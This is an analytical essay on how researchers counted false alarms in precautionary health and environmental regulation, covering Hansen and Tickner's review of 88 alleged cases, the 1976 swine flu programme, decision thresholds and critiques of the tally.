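# False alarms of the precautionary principle and what they imply for regulating speculative AI harms

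## How did researchers count false alarms in precautionary regulation?

The precautionary principle is a rule for governments deciding how to respond to a possible danger before scientists know whether it is real. In its common form, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious harm. The idea took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials were studying air pollution and other possible causes of the death of the country's forests. The German Clean Air Act of 1974 contained an early legal version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* or "foresight principle", according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Over the next two decades, negotiators wrote precaution into agreements on the ozone layer, the North Sea and the climate, and into the European Union's Maastricht Treaty.

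The wording of the precautionary principle varies, and this affects what it requires. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This version does not oblige governments to act, and it allows them to weigh costs.

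The usual reference for the strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which 32 academics, officials, campaigners and others drew up in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. Cost is not a factor, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the activity. Joel Tickner of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, one of the 32, later helped to count the principle's false alarms.

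### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator facing an uncertain risk can make two mistakes. A regulatory false positive, or false alarm, is acting against a risk that turns out not to exist. A false negative is failing to act, or acting late, despite warnings of a harm that turns out to be real. Asbestos is the classic false negative. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring the people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, by which time asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

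For a given state of knowledge, a regulator who acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer real harms but raise more false alarms. The European Environment Agency described regulation as a balance between being too restrictive on innovation and too permissive about hazards. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. In London in 1854, the physician John Snow recommended removing the handle from a water pump that he suspected of spreading cholera. Most of his colleagues thought he was wrong about the cause. If they were right, removing the handle would inconvenience residents, who would have to walk further for water. If Snow was right, leaving it on could kill people. The philosopher Erik Persson (2016) argues more generally that extra precaution is justified when missing a real harm would be worse than raising a false alarm.

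Critics of the principle think its supporters have neglected one side of this balance. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reviewed a series of environmental and health scares in a 1995 book and judged many of them baseless. He also argued that precaution stifles new technology. John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gave a 2004 lecture on the "perils" of the principle, citing nuclear power and mobile phones as examples of exaggerated fear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more abstract objection in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), an article published by the Cato Institute. He wrote that the strong version, taken seriously, gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Regulation can itself do harm, so a rule against risking harm also forbids regulating.

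Sunstein's objection is about logic, so counting cases could not settle it. But if precaution leads governments to over-regulate by acting on dangers that do not exist, there should be records of it.

### The missing counterexamples

The European Environment Agency, which supplies the European Union with environmental information, faced this question while preparing its 2001 volume. The book's 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos, were all false negatives, and its editors felt they needed some false positives as well. They asked industry representatives for examples and discussed the suggestions in some detail, but found none suitable. They were also referred to *Facts Versus Fears*, a 1998 publication by Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon of the American Council on Science and Health, which contained some 25 alleged cases. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen. The agency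 reported that, on closer examination, the cases were not robust enough for the people who had recommended the book to accept the offer. Two other candidates remained: the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea, and the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000.

The European Environment Agency's first volume on precaution included no false alarms, so its editors could be suspected of choosing cases to suit their conclusion. The principle already had many critics. Prospect's review of the volume, *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), ran under a line describing the principle as "the cowardice of a pampered society". The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), listed the absence of false positives as an "acknowledged gap" in the first and covered the subject in the first chapter after the introduction.

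Steffen Foss Hansen, a Danish researcher, had done most of the groundwork by then. He examined the cases one by one in a 2004 master's thesis at Roskilde University. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the journal article that followed, and *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) is a chapter in the agency's second volume. Each publication covers 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and his coauthors accept the same four as real in both.

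### What counts as a false alarm

Earlier writers on the subject had used a loose vocabulary ("health scares", "eco-myths", "regulatory abuse") and seldom stated their criteria. Many of them counted any case in which someone had raised a fear that they considered unfounded. Hansen and his co-authors wanted something narrower, and their definition has two parts. A case is a regulatory false positive if:

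1. regulatory authorities suspected that an activity posed a risk and acted on that suspicion, by implementing measures aimed at mitigating the risk; and
2. scientific evidence that became available later gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected.

Under the first part of the definition, bans, restrictions and labelling requirements count as measures, but decisions to study a risk further or add a substance to a list of chemicals of concern do not. Product withdrawals driven by customers' fears or companies' legal concerns do not count either, because no government required them. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that some people would regard an agency's programmes or public statements as regulation in effect. The definition does include measures that officials took on a suspicion, even if they did not invoke the precautionary principle or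 had never heard of it.

"High confidence" in the second part comes from a five-step scale that two climate scientists, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider, devised for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Very high confidence means 95 to 100%, high 67 to 95%, medium 33 to 67%, low 5 to 33%, and very low below 5%. In numerical terms, a case therefore qualifies if the evidence makes it at least two-thirds likely that the suspected risk was absent. This is not an extreme requirement, since it leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the regulators were right. In practice, the researchers assessed cases by reading expert reviews and did not calculate a percentage for each one. They defend the threshold as comparable to the strength of evidence that regulators often want before taking preventive action.

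### Where the 88 cases came from

The researchers listed every environmental or health case they found that somebody had called a false alarm, rather than surveying regulations and checking how each had turned out. To find these cases, they searched the literature for terms such as "false positives", "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed up the references, looked through relevant websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

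Four books supplied 51 of the 88 entries on the list. *Facts Versus Fears* is a source for 28, though it had yielded no usable example for the 2001 volume. Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* (2001) accounts for another 15, and the rest come from Wildavsky's book and Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004). Critics of environmental regulation wrote much of this literature, so the list is roughly what the principle's opponents considered their best examples, plus many they included to add bulk. The two candidates from 2001, sewage sludge and the millennium bug, are not on the list.

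Next, the researchers checked each accusation against scientific sources in a fixed order of preference. They looked first for recent reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, the IPCC or the European Commission's scientific committees. If there were none, they turned to national institutions like the US Food and Drug Administration or Britain's Royal Society. They reviewed the journal literature themselves only if both were lacking. They usually accepted a case as a false alarm if the expert bodies agreed that the risk was absent, and usually rejected it if the bodies disagreed. They could still accept a case despite some dissent if a reasonable explanation for the conflicting results favoured the "false alarm" reading and most scientists in the field found that explanation valid.

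They also looked up what regulators had done in each case, when, and why. If a case that critics describe as a false alarm did not meet the definition, they recorded the reason. They call these cases "mistaken false positives" and categorize them by reason.

### The five kinds of mistaken false positive

Hansen and Tickner classified a case as a **real risk** when critics had said there was nothing to worry about but the evidence showed a hazard and people or ecosystems exposed to it. Their example is acid rain. Wildavsky, and separately Joseph Bast and his co-authors, had written that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. In 1996 the federal research programme on acid rain published an integrated assessment, which found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be suffering. But sulphur and nitrogen deposition had damaged some highly sensitive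 ones, particularly the high-elevation spruce and fir forests of the eastern United States, and might damage more if it did not fall. That was enough for Hansen and Tickner to classify the risk as real. The critics had a point about most forests, so a risk could be a good deal smaller than the original alarm and still be counted as real.

**"The jury is still out."** In these cases, the hazard or exposure was uncertain, or experts disputed the evidence, so nobody could be highly confident of safety. The 2013 chapter placed mobile phones in this category. Most expert reviews had concluded that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but there was not enough information about longer use. Some pooled analyses of Nordic and British data had found more gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where long-term users held the phone. Much of the research concerned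 analogue phones, which had already gone out of use, and no one had completed a study of children. The authors criticise the critics for mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

Moving a chemical from this category to a safer one is hard. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence that a chemical does not cause cancer in humans before classifying it as "probably not carcinogenic". That class contained one chemical when the chapter was written.

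**Unregulated alarms** fail the first half of the definition, whatever the science shows. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no association, and ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the interpretation in 2004. Vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell in the meantime as parents acted on the fear. Several critics cited the affair as a case of precaution doing damage, although no regulator stopped or restricted the vaccine and health agencies around the world kept strongly recommending it.

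The category **"too narrow a definition of risk"** covers cases where a critic may be right that a product does not cause the particular harm under discussion but wrong that it is safe. One case is the claimed link between hair dyes and certain cancers. There may be documented evidence that a substance cleared of causing one cancer causes another, and a substance found safe for human health may be known to damage the environment.

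Hansen and Tickner discuss nuclear power at greater length. Graham had blamed precaution for a de facto halt to new American reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and for the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the danger to people living near the plants was only one of the issues, along with radioactive waste and the cost of the electricity. Utilities had begun to scale back their plans well before the accident, and by late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned projects and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner also note that a de facto halt is not a regulation, so the case could equally have been classified as an unregulated alarm.

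**Risk-risk trade-offs.** In these cases, acting against one risk creates or increases another. Producers have long used nitrites to cure bacon and ham. The salts suppress the bacterium that causes botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can react to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban in the late 1970s but decided against it because no single substitute did everything nitrites did. Instead, in 1978 the Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Lieberman and Kwon had listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. However, the cancer concern had a basis, and the risk of botulism affected how regulators should respond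 to it, not whether it was real.

### The tally

Hansen and Tickner say that real risks and open cases each make up about a third of their 88 cases, and they show the rest in a bar chart without numbers. Counting the entries in their full list of cases gives the exact numbers.

| Category | What put a case there | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Hazard and exposure both present | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | Uncertain hazard, uncertain exposure or disputed evidence | 32 |
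| Unregulated alarm | Alarm raised, no regulatory action | 11 |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | Another hazard, with exposure to it | 7 |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Action against one risk, with a countervailing risk | 6 |
| Regulatory false positive | Both parts of the definition met | 4 |
| **Total** | | **88** |

The four are the American responses to Southern corn leaf blight (a crop disease), swine flu in 1976 and the sweetener saccharin, and the restrictions on food irradiation, which count only with respect to consumers' health. They make up a little under 5% of the list. Two of them, saccharin and food irradiation, are among the 28 entries in *Facts Versus Fears*, a better result than its reception in 2001 would suggest. None of the 15 entries from *Junk Science Judo* is among the four.

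The researchers found a real risk in 28 of the 84 alleged false alarms. In 32 others, the largest group, they found that no one could yet tell whether the risk was real. The result therefore does not show that all 84 warnings were justified.

### Why so few, according to the authors

In 2007 Hansen and colleagues concluded that concerns about false positives are not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future. The 2013 chapter reaches much the same conclusion and adds that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The authors acknowledge that the sorting involved judgement. Other researchers might draw the line between an open case and a false positive elsewhere, or count an agency's public campaign as regulation, and would get a somewhat different number. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony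 Cox called the criteria questionable. The authors answered that their procedure was open enough for others to repeat, and that the main finding was secure because there were so many cases.

Hansen and Tickner were surprised to find so few false alarms, given how much critics had written about over-regulation, and they offer two sorts of explanation. The first concerns why so many of the cases on the critics' list turned out not to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some were put forward strategically. Leaked documents, including a lobbyist's memo advising the chemical industry on fighting tighter rules in California, indicate that some regulated companies recruit reputable scientists, media experts and politicians in advance. When a product comes under suspicion, these people go to the press to deny the risk or stress how uncertain it is, whether or not the risk is real. Complaining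 of over-regulation is another of these tactics. The chapter does not trace any of the 88 cases to such a campaign, so this is a conjecture about the literature as a whole.

A second kind of explanation for why agencies produced so few genuine false alarms is that they were already trying hard to avoid them. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued that a preference for false negatives over false positives seems to fit scientific practice better. She adds that people with a stake in a technology carry out many of the risk assessments, and that assessors usually assign zero risk to hazards nobody has identified. Writing in 1987 about how health agencies respond to environmental problems, David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden pointed to the agencies' own incentives. An agency that admits to a problem has to do something about it, and may be asked why it did not act sooner. The remedy often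 conflicts with economic development, and the affected industry may accuse the agency of creating hysteria.

The law also slows regulation, especially in the United States. Before an agency can restrict anything, it may have to produce a cost-benefit analysis and prepare to defend its rule in court. These procedures have become more burdensome since the 1970s, a trend the legal scholar Thomas McGarity calls the "ossification" of rule-making. Agencies often cannot act quickly on an uncertain hazard unless severe harm is imminent.

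## What did the four confirmed false alarms cost, and were they mistakes?

In the swine flu case, American officials did think severe harm might be imminent, and within about nine weeks of identifying a new virus they had a law funding enough vaccine for the whole population. Swine flu is also the only one of the four false alarms with detailed accounts, so most of what we know about the consequences of such mistakes comes from it.

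### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey, began falling ill with respiratory infections. Laboratories traced many of the cases to that winter's ordinary flu, but five men, including a recruit who died on 4 February, had a virus normally confined to pigs. It was similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Stored blood samples revealed eight more patients. None of those interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing between people. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) estimates that about 230 recruits were infected. The virus vanished from the base in February, and nobody isolated it elsewhere.

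The outbreak fitted several theories of the time. Scientists thought new flu strains appeared in small numbers at the end of one season and returned in force the next. Major epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an eleven-year cycle, and some believed that virulent strains came back after 60 or 70 years. Few people under 50 would have had antibodies. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study requested by the government, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg blamed specialists' overconfidence in "theories spun from meagre evidence".

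On 10 March the outside experts who advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the outbreak. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20%, but they did not share these figures with each other. Senior officials then described the threat in stronger terms. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" that the virus would spread widely. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

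One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the disease reappeared. He thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people, especially 200 million of them. Sencer's staff had already rejected the idea. A vaccinated person needs two weeks to become immune, but flu develops within days, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country before clinics could vaccinate enough people. Storing the vaccine was also a political risk, because if people died while it sat in a refrigerator, officials would have to explain why.

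Sencer's memo combined manufacture and mass vaccination into a single decision, due within two weeks. Only manufacture was that urgent, because producers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

The evidence for a pandemic then weakened. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. By June no outbreak had appeared in the southern hemisphere, where the flu season was nearing its peak. Albert Sabin, the polio vaccine pioneer who had stood beside Ford at the announcement, now argued for stockpiling the vaccine and training volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. The CDC replied that most local programmes would need two to three months, and that a pandemic strain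 could spread widely in less than two. Most of the advisers agreed with the CDC.

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until the government took on most of the legal risk. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse, six of them fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter.

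Later CDC data put the risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000 for vaccinated people, eleven times the rate in unvaccinated people, and put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Across 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a more recent review, gives a similar figure, one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, but notes that later studies of the link have been inconsistent.

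Hansen and Tickner report that the swine flu programme cost over $100 million in federal spending, $24 million in state and local spending, and $83 million in indemnities arising from more than 4,100 lawsuits. They think legal and administrative costs probably brought the bill for the lawsuits to about $100 million, for a total near $225 million. The claims took years to settle, and by December 1978 the government had paid only 11 of them, about $36,600 in total, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office's *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) found that the effort had also diverted funds from venereal disease control and school immunisation, with effects that nobody could measure.

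### Irradiated food, saccharin and corn blight

Irradiating food with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams kills insects and bacteria and delays ripening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved irradiation of canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, among other problems. The agency approved little more until the 1980s. Critics also feared that radiation created carcinogens in food, but nearly all the chemicals they were concerned about turned out to occur naturally in food or to form in ordinary cooking. In 1981 a World Health Organization review concluded that food irradiated at doses below 10 kilograys was safe, and later expert reviews agreed. The FDA allowed irradiation of spices in 1983, and later of fruit, vegetables, meat and eggs.

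No one has worked out the full cost of the delay in approving food irradiation. One estimate put American losses from food-borne disease at up to $5.3 billion a year, but irradiation would have prevented only part of this. The Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Many shoppers did not want irradiated food, so earlier approval might not have brought the full savings. The case counts as a false alarm only for consumers' health, because Hansen and Tickner found no comparable evidence that irradiation was safe for workers.

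The saccharin scare began when researchers found that the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. In 1977 the United States required a warning label. Later research indicated that the mechanism did not operate in humans, and the government eventually dropped the requirement. Hansen and Tickner give no figure for the cost.

Southern corn leaf blight devastated American corn in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return in 1971 and decided on extra planting to make up for the losses. The blight did return but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed. Little has been written about the episode, and the chapter gives no cost for it either.

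Critics of precaution mostly worry about governments banning useful new technologies, and of the four cases only irradiation resembles that. The other measures were a vaccination drive, a label on a product that stayed on sale, and a larger crop. With swine flu, the precaution caused the physical harm. Alexander's argument for holding back the vaccine was also precautionary, so caution about the virus and caution about the vaccine supported opposite policies.

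### Bad outcome or bad decision?

A decision can turn out badly and still have been reasonable given what people knew when they made it. The planned cost of swine flu vaccination was $135 million. The 1957 pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion, and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion, in medical care, lost production and other economic effects of illness and death. By a rough calculation, if vaccination prevented all the losses from a pandemic like that of 1968, it would be worth its cost whenever the chance of such a pandemic exceeded 135/3,900, or about 3.5%. If it prevented only half the losses, the chance would have to exceed about 7%.

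| Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability, 1968-sized pandemic | Break-even probability, 1957-sized pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Half | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| 16% | 22% | 12% |

The values in the first two rows fall mostly in the lower part of the advisers' range of 2 to 20%, so the plan looked like a reasonable bet to anyone whose estimate was not near the bottom of that range. The last row is closer to what the programme delivered. The programme vaccinated about a fifth of the population, and *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart, 1977), testimony for the General Accounting Office, reported that officials expected the vaccine to protect 70 to 90% of recipients. At 80% protection, that would protect 16% of Americans. More people would presumably have sought vaccination if the flu had appeared, but manufacturers were late and 43 million doses short.

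The calculation's most important omission is the value of the lives lost to a pandemic or to the vaccine. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 people and the 1968 one about 33,000, but the dollar figures include only the economic effects of those deaths. At the death rate found later, vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100. Measured in deaths alone, a fully effective programme would have been worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic like 1968's was above 0.3%. Counting lives strengthens the case for acting, although nobody in March 1976 knew the vaccine's death rate. The calculation also omits non-fatal injuries, the damage to other health programmes and the chance of a pandemic as severe as 1918's.

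They also compare vaccination with doing nothing, although stockpiling the vaccine was another option. Sencer's budget allotted $100 million of its $134 million to the vaccine itself, so stockpiling would have saved only about a quarter of the planned cost. But unless the flu appeared, it would have avoided the Guillain-Barré cases and the lawsuits, which accounted for nearly half the final cost. The response to a real pandemic, however, would have been slower.

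Hansen and Tickner conclude that even in hindsight it is "not at all obvious" that mass vaccination was the wrong decision. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had predicted a pandemic and advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and the programme's manager, Donald Millar, argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, but they also call the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix "worthy of serious question and debate".

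Neustadt and Fineberg make the more useful criticism that the government decided more in March than it had to. Ordering the vaccine then was easy to defend. Starting injections in October was harder to justify after months without another outbreak, though experts polled early that autumn still saw a case for vaccinating people over 25.

The saccharin label was a reasonable response to the rat studies, since nobody could have known that the mechanism was specific to rats. The Department of Agriculture could not have foreseen the weather. Withdrawing approval for irradiated bacon was also reasonable in 1968, but by Hansen and Tickner's own account there had been general agreement on the technology's safety for some time before 1981. Of the four, irradiation is the easiest to call a mistake on the evidence of the time, because regulators were slow to change their minds.

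### How strong does the evidence have to be?

The swine flu sum is a special case of a general rule from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics concerned with making yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies it to precaution. To keep expected costs as low as possible, a regulator should act when:

**likelihood ratio > (P(no harm) / P(harm)) × (extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a missed harm)**

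The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the risk is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the risk is not real. A ratio of 5 means the evidence is five times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help either way.

P(harm) is the probability that the risk is real before considering this evidence, and P(no harm) is one minus that. A natural starting point for P(harm) is the base rate, the share of similar suspected risks that prove real.

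The extra cost of a false alarm is how much more it costs to act than to leave things alone when there is no danger. The extra cost of a missed harm is how much more it costs to leave things alone than to act when the danger is real. Comparing the two options matters because action costs something even when it is justified, and may not prevent all the damage.

Suppose a missed harm would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the prior probability of harm is 10%, the threshold is (0.9/0.1) × (1/20) = 0.45, so the regulator should act without any evidence specific to the risk, and even on evidence that points mildly towards safety. If the prior probability is 1%, the same 20-to-1 ratio gives a threshold of (0.99/0.01) × (1/20) = 4.95, so the evidence has to be about five times as likely under danger as under safety.

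A sensible policy can therefore produce many false alarms. A regulator who faced a series of 10% risks with these costs, and no further evidence on any of them, should act every time and would raise a false alarm nine times out of ten.

For swine flu, the advisers' probabilities already took Fort Dix into account, so the likelihood ratio should be 1 to avoid counting the outbreak twice. With a fully effective vaccine, a false alarm costs $135 million extra and a missed 1968-sized pandemic costs $3,900 million minus $135 million. The rule then gives a break-even probability of 3.5%, the same as before.

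Kaivanto stresses that the costs depend on the particular measure, so there is no general answer to whether a risk justifies precaution. Vaccination and stockpiling have different thresholds, as do a ban and a label. A measure that creates a danger of its own, as the vaccine did, has a higher threshold because false alarms do more damage and justified action does less good. Kaivanto also counts the value of keeping options open. Allowing an irreversible activity gives up the chance to decide later with better evidence, which makes missing a real harm worse. In 1976 this favoured the stockpile, since officials could release stored vaccine later but could not take back an injection.

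### Do false alarms pass quickly and spur innovation?

Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms tend to do less lasting damage than missed harms, because regulators can catch over-regulation quickly and it may affect relatively few parties. Their four cases only partly support this. The swine flu and corn measures were each planned around a single season and largely ended on their own. But the saccharin label stayed until scientists understood the rat results, which Hansen and Tickner say was a slow process, and the FDA took 15 years to go from withdrawing approval for irradiated bacon to approving irradiated spices. The swine flu measure also affected many people, since 40 million were vaccinated.

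The chapter also claims that all four false alarms led to innovation. The swine flu programme left a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The blight prompted research on genetic diversity in crops, while saccharin and irradiation became two of the most thoroughly tested hazards. But most of this is research into the suspected danger or the response to it, rather than new products. The only product example is saccharin, whose availability had discouraged companies from developing more expensive sweeteners. The chapter does not estimate what the same money and scientists would have achieved otherwise, or what irradiation companies might have developed with earlier approval. The cases show that a false alarm can have useful by-products, but not that these outweigh its costs.

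One of the chapter's practical lessons is that regulators should compare alternatives before acting, because a false alarm does less damage when people have other ways to get the same benefit. Irradiation fits this lesson because better hygiene in food production also reduces contamination. Saccharin fits less well because, according to the chapter, it had held back its competitors. The label probably did limited harm because people could still buy the product.

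Hansen and Tickner also urge officials to be open about disagreement. In 1976 Ford asked a room of experts whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke. Alexander was not there because the White House aide who drew up the invitation list did not know him and no one else suggested him. One expert at the meeting later regretted not telling the president to wait until the threat was clearly real.

The lesson with the most support is to plan for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the government for not preparing to reconsider, and Ahart recommended that future programmes based on very limited data be formally re-evaluated at set points. Hansen and Tickner say more research could not have prevented any of the four false alarms. That may be right about the initial decisions, but in the swine flu case, waiting was enough to produce useful evidence. In March, the government could have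 set a number of months without a new outbreak after which it would stockpile the vaccine instead of vaccinating people.

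## Does the count of four in 88 hold up?

The dispute is over the 84 cases that Hansen and his co-authors rejected, and how much anyone can conclude from a list of complaints about regulation. Few critics would question the four cases that the team accepted as false alarms.

### Did the researchers call too many risks real?

Cox called it an excellent idea to test the precautionary principle against its record. But he objected that the researchers had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He wrote that criteria like theirs could classify even a nonexistent risk as "real", which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

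He gave six examples. The researchers had treated a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or because a threat had occurred. They had mistaken regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions for true values. They had relied on an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil when they judged dioxin. They had also treated associations in epidemiological studies, some of them ambiguous, as established causes.

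Regulators who estimate a cancer risk from animal tests often report an upper bound, a figure that the true risk has only a small chance of exceeding. According to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, assessors build caution into so many steps that the final figure is often orders of magnitude above the risk to an average exposed person. For example, five steps that each overstate the risk threefold would together overstate it 243-fold. The institute was hardly neutral, since it also published *Junk Science Judo*, but the meaning of an upper bound is not in dispute. An upper bound is a poor basis for deciding, years later, whether the danger was real, even though it can be a sensible basis for setting a limit.

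Several of the 28 "real" cases look open to these objections. Hansen and Tickner set no minimum dose for a real risk, so benzene in Perrier bottled water qualifies however little a bottle contained. Dioxin and Times Beach, a Missouri town known for dioxin contamination, have separate entries. The flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate is listed without an explanation. But the 28 also include the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so Cox's objections could remove some of the cases but not all of them.

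The researchers replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. Hansen and Tickner's appeal to the large number of cases does not answer this objection, because criteria that favour a verdict of "real" will favour it in case after case. The openness of their method helps more, though the 2013 chapter gives only a short verdict on most cases, and the reasons are in Hansen's thesis.

Even if Cox is right, the number of confirmed false alarms does not automatically rise. A case that no longer counts as a real risk becomes an open one, unless the evidence gives at least 67% confidence that the risk was absent. If six of the 28 became open cases, there would still be four confirmed false alarms, but 38 open cases instead of 32. The highest possible number of false alarms among the confirmed and open cases would then rise from 36 to 42.

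### Small risks and trade-offs

Critics charge that precaution leads to regulation of risks that do not exist and over-regulation of minor ones. Hansen and colleagues mentioned both problems in 2007, but their definition covers only the first. By that definition, a risk would count as real even if a government spent a fortune to prevent a handful of illnesses. Hansen and Tickner say that whether a regulation is excessive is controversial and highly subjective. That is true, but a good part of the critics' case depends on whether regulations are excessive.

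The National Academies, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, point out that most regulatory decisions concern how dangerous a substance is and how low to set the limit, rather than whether it is dangerous. This is partly reassuring, because a small error in a limit that is close to the ideal level causes little net loss to society. The value of the illness prevented nearly offsets the money spent on extra strictness. As a rule of thumb, doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Bans are harder to justify, since the last remaining uses of a substance tend to be the most valuable. The academies add that the argument may not apply to biotechnology or climate change. Over-regulation of small risks could therefore be common and mostly cause small losses, or it could include some mistakes that cause very large ones, and we can't tell which from the count of 88 cases.

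The six risk-risk trade-offs raise a similar problem, because a measure against a real risk can still do more harm than good. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, studied such cases separately, asking why the second risk had emerged and how regulators could have avoided it. They concluded that trade-offs are not a reasonable argument against precaution either, and that good decision-making should anticipate and reduce them. John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener disagreed, and Hansen and Tickner (2008) replied in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*. Whether a better measure was available matters for future policy, but the harm from the measure regulators chose still counts as a harm of acting.

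Nuclear power shows how large this omission could be. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 report on American reactors that put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one accident every 2.5 to 250 years, so the fear had some basis. But Graham complained that the United States had come to depend on fossil fuels instead. The list of 88 counts air pollution, acid rain and global warming as real risks, and burning fossil fuels contributes to all three. By Hansen and Tickner's own verdicts, then, a halt to new reactors that kept coal plants running did some harm, which they do not estimate.

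Precaution would not be to blame for all of that harm. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected, and utilities were cutting both coal and nuclear projects. Nuclear projects were affected more because they needed more capital. To estimate the deaths precaution caused, someone would have to work out how many reactors would have gone ahead without the fear of accidents, what replaced their electricity, and how many people the replacement killed.

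### Four out of what?

The figure of 4.5% is the share of alleged false alarms that passed a strict test, not the share of precautionary measures that were mistaken. Calculating the latter would require a list of all precautionary measures and a verdict on each, which nobody has.

The total of 88 depends on how much the critics wrote. Each weak complaint on the list lowers the percentage without changing how often regulators were wrong. The percentage also depends on how the open cases are classified.

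| Cases included | False alarms | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alleged false alarms | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Without the 15 entries from *Junk Science Judo* | 4 | 73 | 5.5% |
| Only the entries from *Facts Versus Fears* | 2 | 28 | 7% |
| Only cases settled as real or false | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| All cases, if every open one proved false | 36 | 88 | 41% |
| Only settled cases, if every open one proved false | 36 | 64 | 56% |

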